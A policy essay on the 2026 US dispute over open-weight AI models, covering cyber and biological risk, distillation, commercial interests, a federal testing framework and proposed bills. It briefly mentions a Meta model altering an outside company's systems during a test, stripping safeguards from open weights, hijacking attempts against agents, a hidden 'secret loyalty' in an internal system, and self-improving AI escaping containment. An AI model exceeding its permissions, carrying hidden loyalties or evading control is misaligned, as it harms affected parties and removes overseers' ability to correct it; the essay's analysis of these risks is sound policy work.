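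His second fear is misuse and misalignment. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of both, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that risk, since the people who want to build weapons are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

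| Question | The letter | Amodei | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No | None |
| Do they help competition and give customers control? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses | Slight |
| How should the law treat abusive distillation? | Targeted rules | Targeted rules | Mostly one of emphasis |
| Do they make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes | Not necessarily | Factual |
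| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Yes, in computing | Perhaps the opposite, especially in biology | Factual |
| When should restrictions begin? | After evidence of real harm | After a model fails a test before release | Partly about values |

The reply doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A testing rule that blocks every such model would work much like a ban on the most capable open-weight models.

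The letter's supporters have a similar problem. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. That seems logically right, but it doesn't show that any particular open-weight model is dangerous enough to justify blocking its release.

### Attack and defence in computing and biology

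In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, revisited his prediction about hacking. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little evidence that much had changed.

People called the run of serious software flaws that followed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" undersells the expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get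 victims to visit such a site.

A rise in published flaws is hard to interpret. Defenders publish flaws to fix them, so the number would go up whether they were winning or barely keeping pace. Better measures would be how often attackers exploit a flaw before most users have installed the fix, and how often an open-weight model helped them. Neither number is available, and many attackers would have used closed models or none.

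On biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed.

Early access also helps defenders less in biology than in software security. A software flaw exists before anyone attacks it, so a defender with a better model can find it first. But a new pathogen may not exist until the attacker makes it, so defenders can't design a specific vaccine for it in advance. They can prepare in general ways, such as stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

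That supports Amodei's view that biology needs separate treatment, but not yet his prediction that models will make biological weapons easy to produce. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that restrictions on open models rest on speculative estimates, and that suppliers of dangerous materials can also block misuse. It also claims that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim no longer holds for hacking, but the demand for evidence is still reasonable in biology, where written tests are a poor measure of whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

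Both sides are partly right about safeguards. Open weights helped outsiders study emergent misalignment, but nobody can make people who already have copies of a model adopt the safeguards that such research produces. Amodei himself sees promise in modular training, in which a developer deletes a model's sensitive parts before publishing the rest.

### Distillation, from closed to open

In distillation, a developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the developer publishes that model, anyone can download abilities that were previously available only through a monitored service.

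Amodei says that copying a model by questioning it takes much less computing than training one from scratch and lets Chinese companies get around limits on chips. In his view, it can bring them within a few months of the best US models but not level with them. The copying company needs a better model to question.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts for this, and that in September the National Security Agency and other US agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

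Officials haven't published enough evidence to support Kratsios's claim. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so any copying from the public model must have either been very quick or begun before the June order. Either is possible, since distillation can come late in training. The best evidence would be Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't inspect.

Developers also commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and the letter's signatories warn against sweeping restrictions on it. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates of open models fear that this approach could restrict models whose developers had copied nothing. A rule against fake accounts and breaches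 of contract would reduce that risk more than a rule on distillation itself, though it would be hard to enforce in China.

### Who profits from which rule

Almost everyone in this dispute would gain from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells processors, and every organisation that runs its own model has to buy or rent some. Its letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers but does not mention limits on chip exports, which are the first measure on Amodei's list and would reduce Nvidia's sales.

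Hosts benefit because they can sell access to an open-weight model without paying to train it. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. This is good for customers but makes it harder for the developer to earn back what it spent. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies solve this problem by giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them, so that users come to depend on those instead.

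Closed developers lose business when a cheaper open-weight model is good enough. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, gives some idea of how much. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of that traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peak in 2025. According to a more recent Lawfare article, the figure for 2026 is about 61%, but only among the most used models. These figures overstate Chinese open-weight models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

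David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, thinks closed developers have both real safety concerns and some "commercial anxiety", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

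Anthropic's record doesn't fit the accusation perfectly. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. The bill would have applied to Anthropic too. OpenAI, which signed the open letter, endorsed a version without those provisions. But a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small competitor, so supporting strict rules doesn't prove that a company is acting against its interests.

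### What Washington had decided by December

By the start of December, the federal government had no binding rules specific to open weights. Its main safety measure was voluntary and apparently did not cover open-weight models.

In August the White House turned its June executive order on early government access to AI models into a testing framework, but did not publish the framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework tests the hacking ability of "state-of-the-art" closed models before release, and that officials had not explained why it excludes open-weight models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that CAISI runs the tests, but the government has not confirmed this.

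Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exclusion. The administration wants American companies to publish more open models, and a safety review seems pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. The second reason is weak for this framework, because removing a model's refusals doesn't remove its hacking ability, so a test of that ability is still informative. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss for this reason.

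The exclusion also produces odd results. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a misconfigured test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The framework would apparently cover that version only if Meta kept it closed, even though Meta could withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

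Congress had done little more. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department promote American open models, partly by identifying what stops people from adopting them. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full committee, according to a press release from its sponsor's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the bill would also have the government regularly announce risks from models made by foreign adversaries, and calls that a double standard. The article overstates the bill's progress by saying that Congress had "advanced" it, when only a subcommittee had voted.

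The more ambitious FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would make developers of the most capable models publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop an open-weight model before publication but would be of little use once the weights were public. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done.

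*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president.

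### What each proposal could control

The proposals act at different points, some before a developer trains a model and others after it publishes one.

| Proposal | What it could control | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Whether a developer under US law may publish | Foreign developers, unless their governments cooperate |
| Keeping open models behind the best closed ones | When American developers publish | The pace of Chinese releases |
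| Limits on chip exports | How much computing Chinese developers can use | Models they have already trained |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | How regularly participating companies publish | Companies that decline the offer |
| Public money for safer open models | How good and how cheap the safer models are | People who prefer another model or strip the safeguards |

Testing models before release has the widest support. AI Frontiers, which opposes keeping open models behind closed ones, accepts that the government could require an outside evaluation and a written explanation of the decision to publish. Amodei and MacCarthy want the tests to be mandatory. MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. He compares this to gun control, which he says improves safety even though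 some criminals still get guns.

MacCarthy's plan would do more against casual users than against an organised group, because one smuggled file, unlike a gun, can be copied for any number of people. He accepts that the real difficulty is foreign developers and hosts, and he wants an agreement with China. Amodei also says testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

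Keeping open models somewhat behind the frontier gives defenders time to use the better closed models first. However, Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a US rule would restrict the developers who have the least effect on that lag. AI Frontiers also objects that users would have to rent the best tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". As a partial alternative, the position paper *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading developers to release small "analog" models, which researchers could study without having the full-sized ones.

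Export controls can't recall published weights, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints. Amodei favours controls on chips, because China can make only a limited number of its own. The Lawfare article calls chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. The warning is fair, but the narrowing doesn't show that the controls had no effect. The gap might have closed faster without them, and smuggling and distillation weakened them.

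Congress may tighten the controls anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter limits to the year-end defence bill. The push followed a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a former manager at a company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China.

The Manhattan Institute proposes offering AI developers protection from antitrust law, on the condition that those who accept it publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. Leading developers want this protection so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. Antitrust law discourages competitors from working together, and Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts elsewhere.

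This would give the public something in return for a privilege that might otherwise create the cartel von Thun fears. But the published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, not so good that they hurt the developer's sales, and safe enough to release. The Manhattan Institute admits that this range is narrow. A regular schedule could also pressure the testers to approve a model that was due.

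Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers, who now try to prevent others from distilling their models, could sell the right to do so.

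Some evidence suggests that open models need not be easy to manipulate. In a 2025 CAISI test, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model. This resistance protects a business that uses the model honestly, for example when a malicious web page contains instructions meant for its agent, but it doesn't stop an owner from removing the safeguards. Hedlin's plan therefore depends on methods that delete dangerous abilities before a model is published, and nobody has yet shown that these work on a leading model.

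### The danger inside the laboratories

In November, the LessWrong contributor danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the dispute was a distraction. In his view, the most urgent danger is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable systems, which then do the same, until nobody can contain them. Current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start this process, and most people who download them lack the computing power. The systems leading developers use internally are much further ahead. He wants governments to stop work on the most advanced systems, which wouldn't require a ban on open weights.

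The author discloses that he works for a company that hosts open-weight models, so he has an interest in this conclusion too. But the Hugging Face break-in gives the argument some support. It involved a model that OpenAI had never released, so rules about publication would not have prevented it. Such rules would also not cover a secret loyalty built into a system that only a company's own staff use.

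His argument is about timing and one kind of danger. A criminal can use an open-weight model to attack a hospital even if the model cannot improve itself, so a government could reasonably worry about both misuse and self-improvement. If the leading closed developers stopped and everyone else continued, open-weight models would catch up within months, and a halt would then have to cover their developers too.
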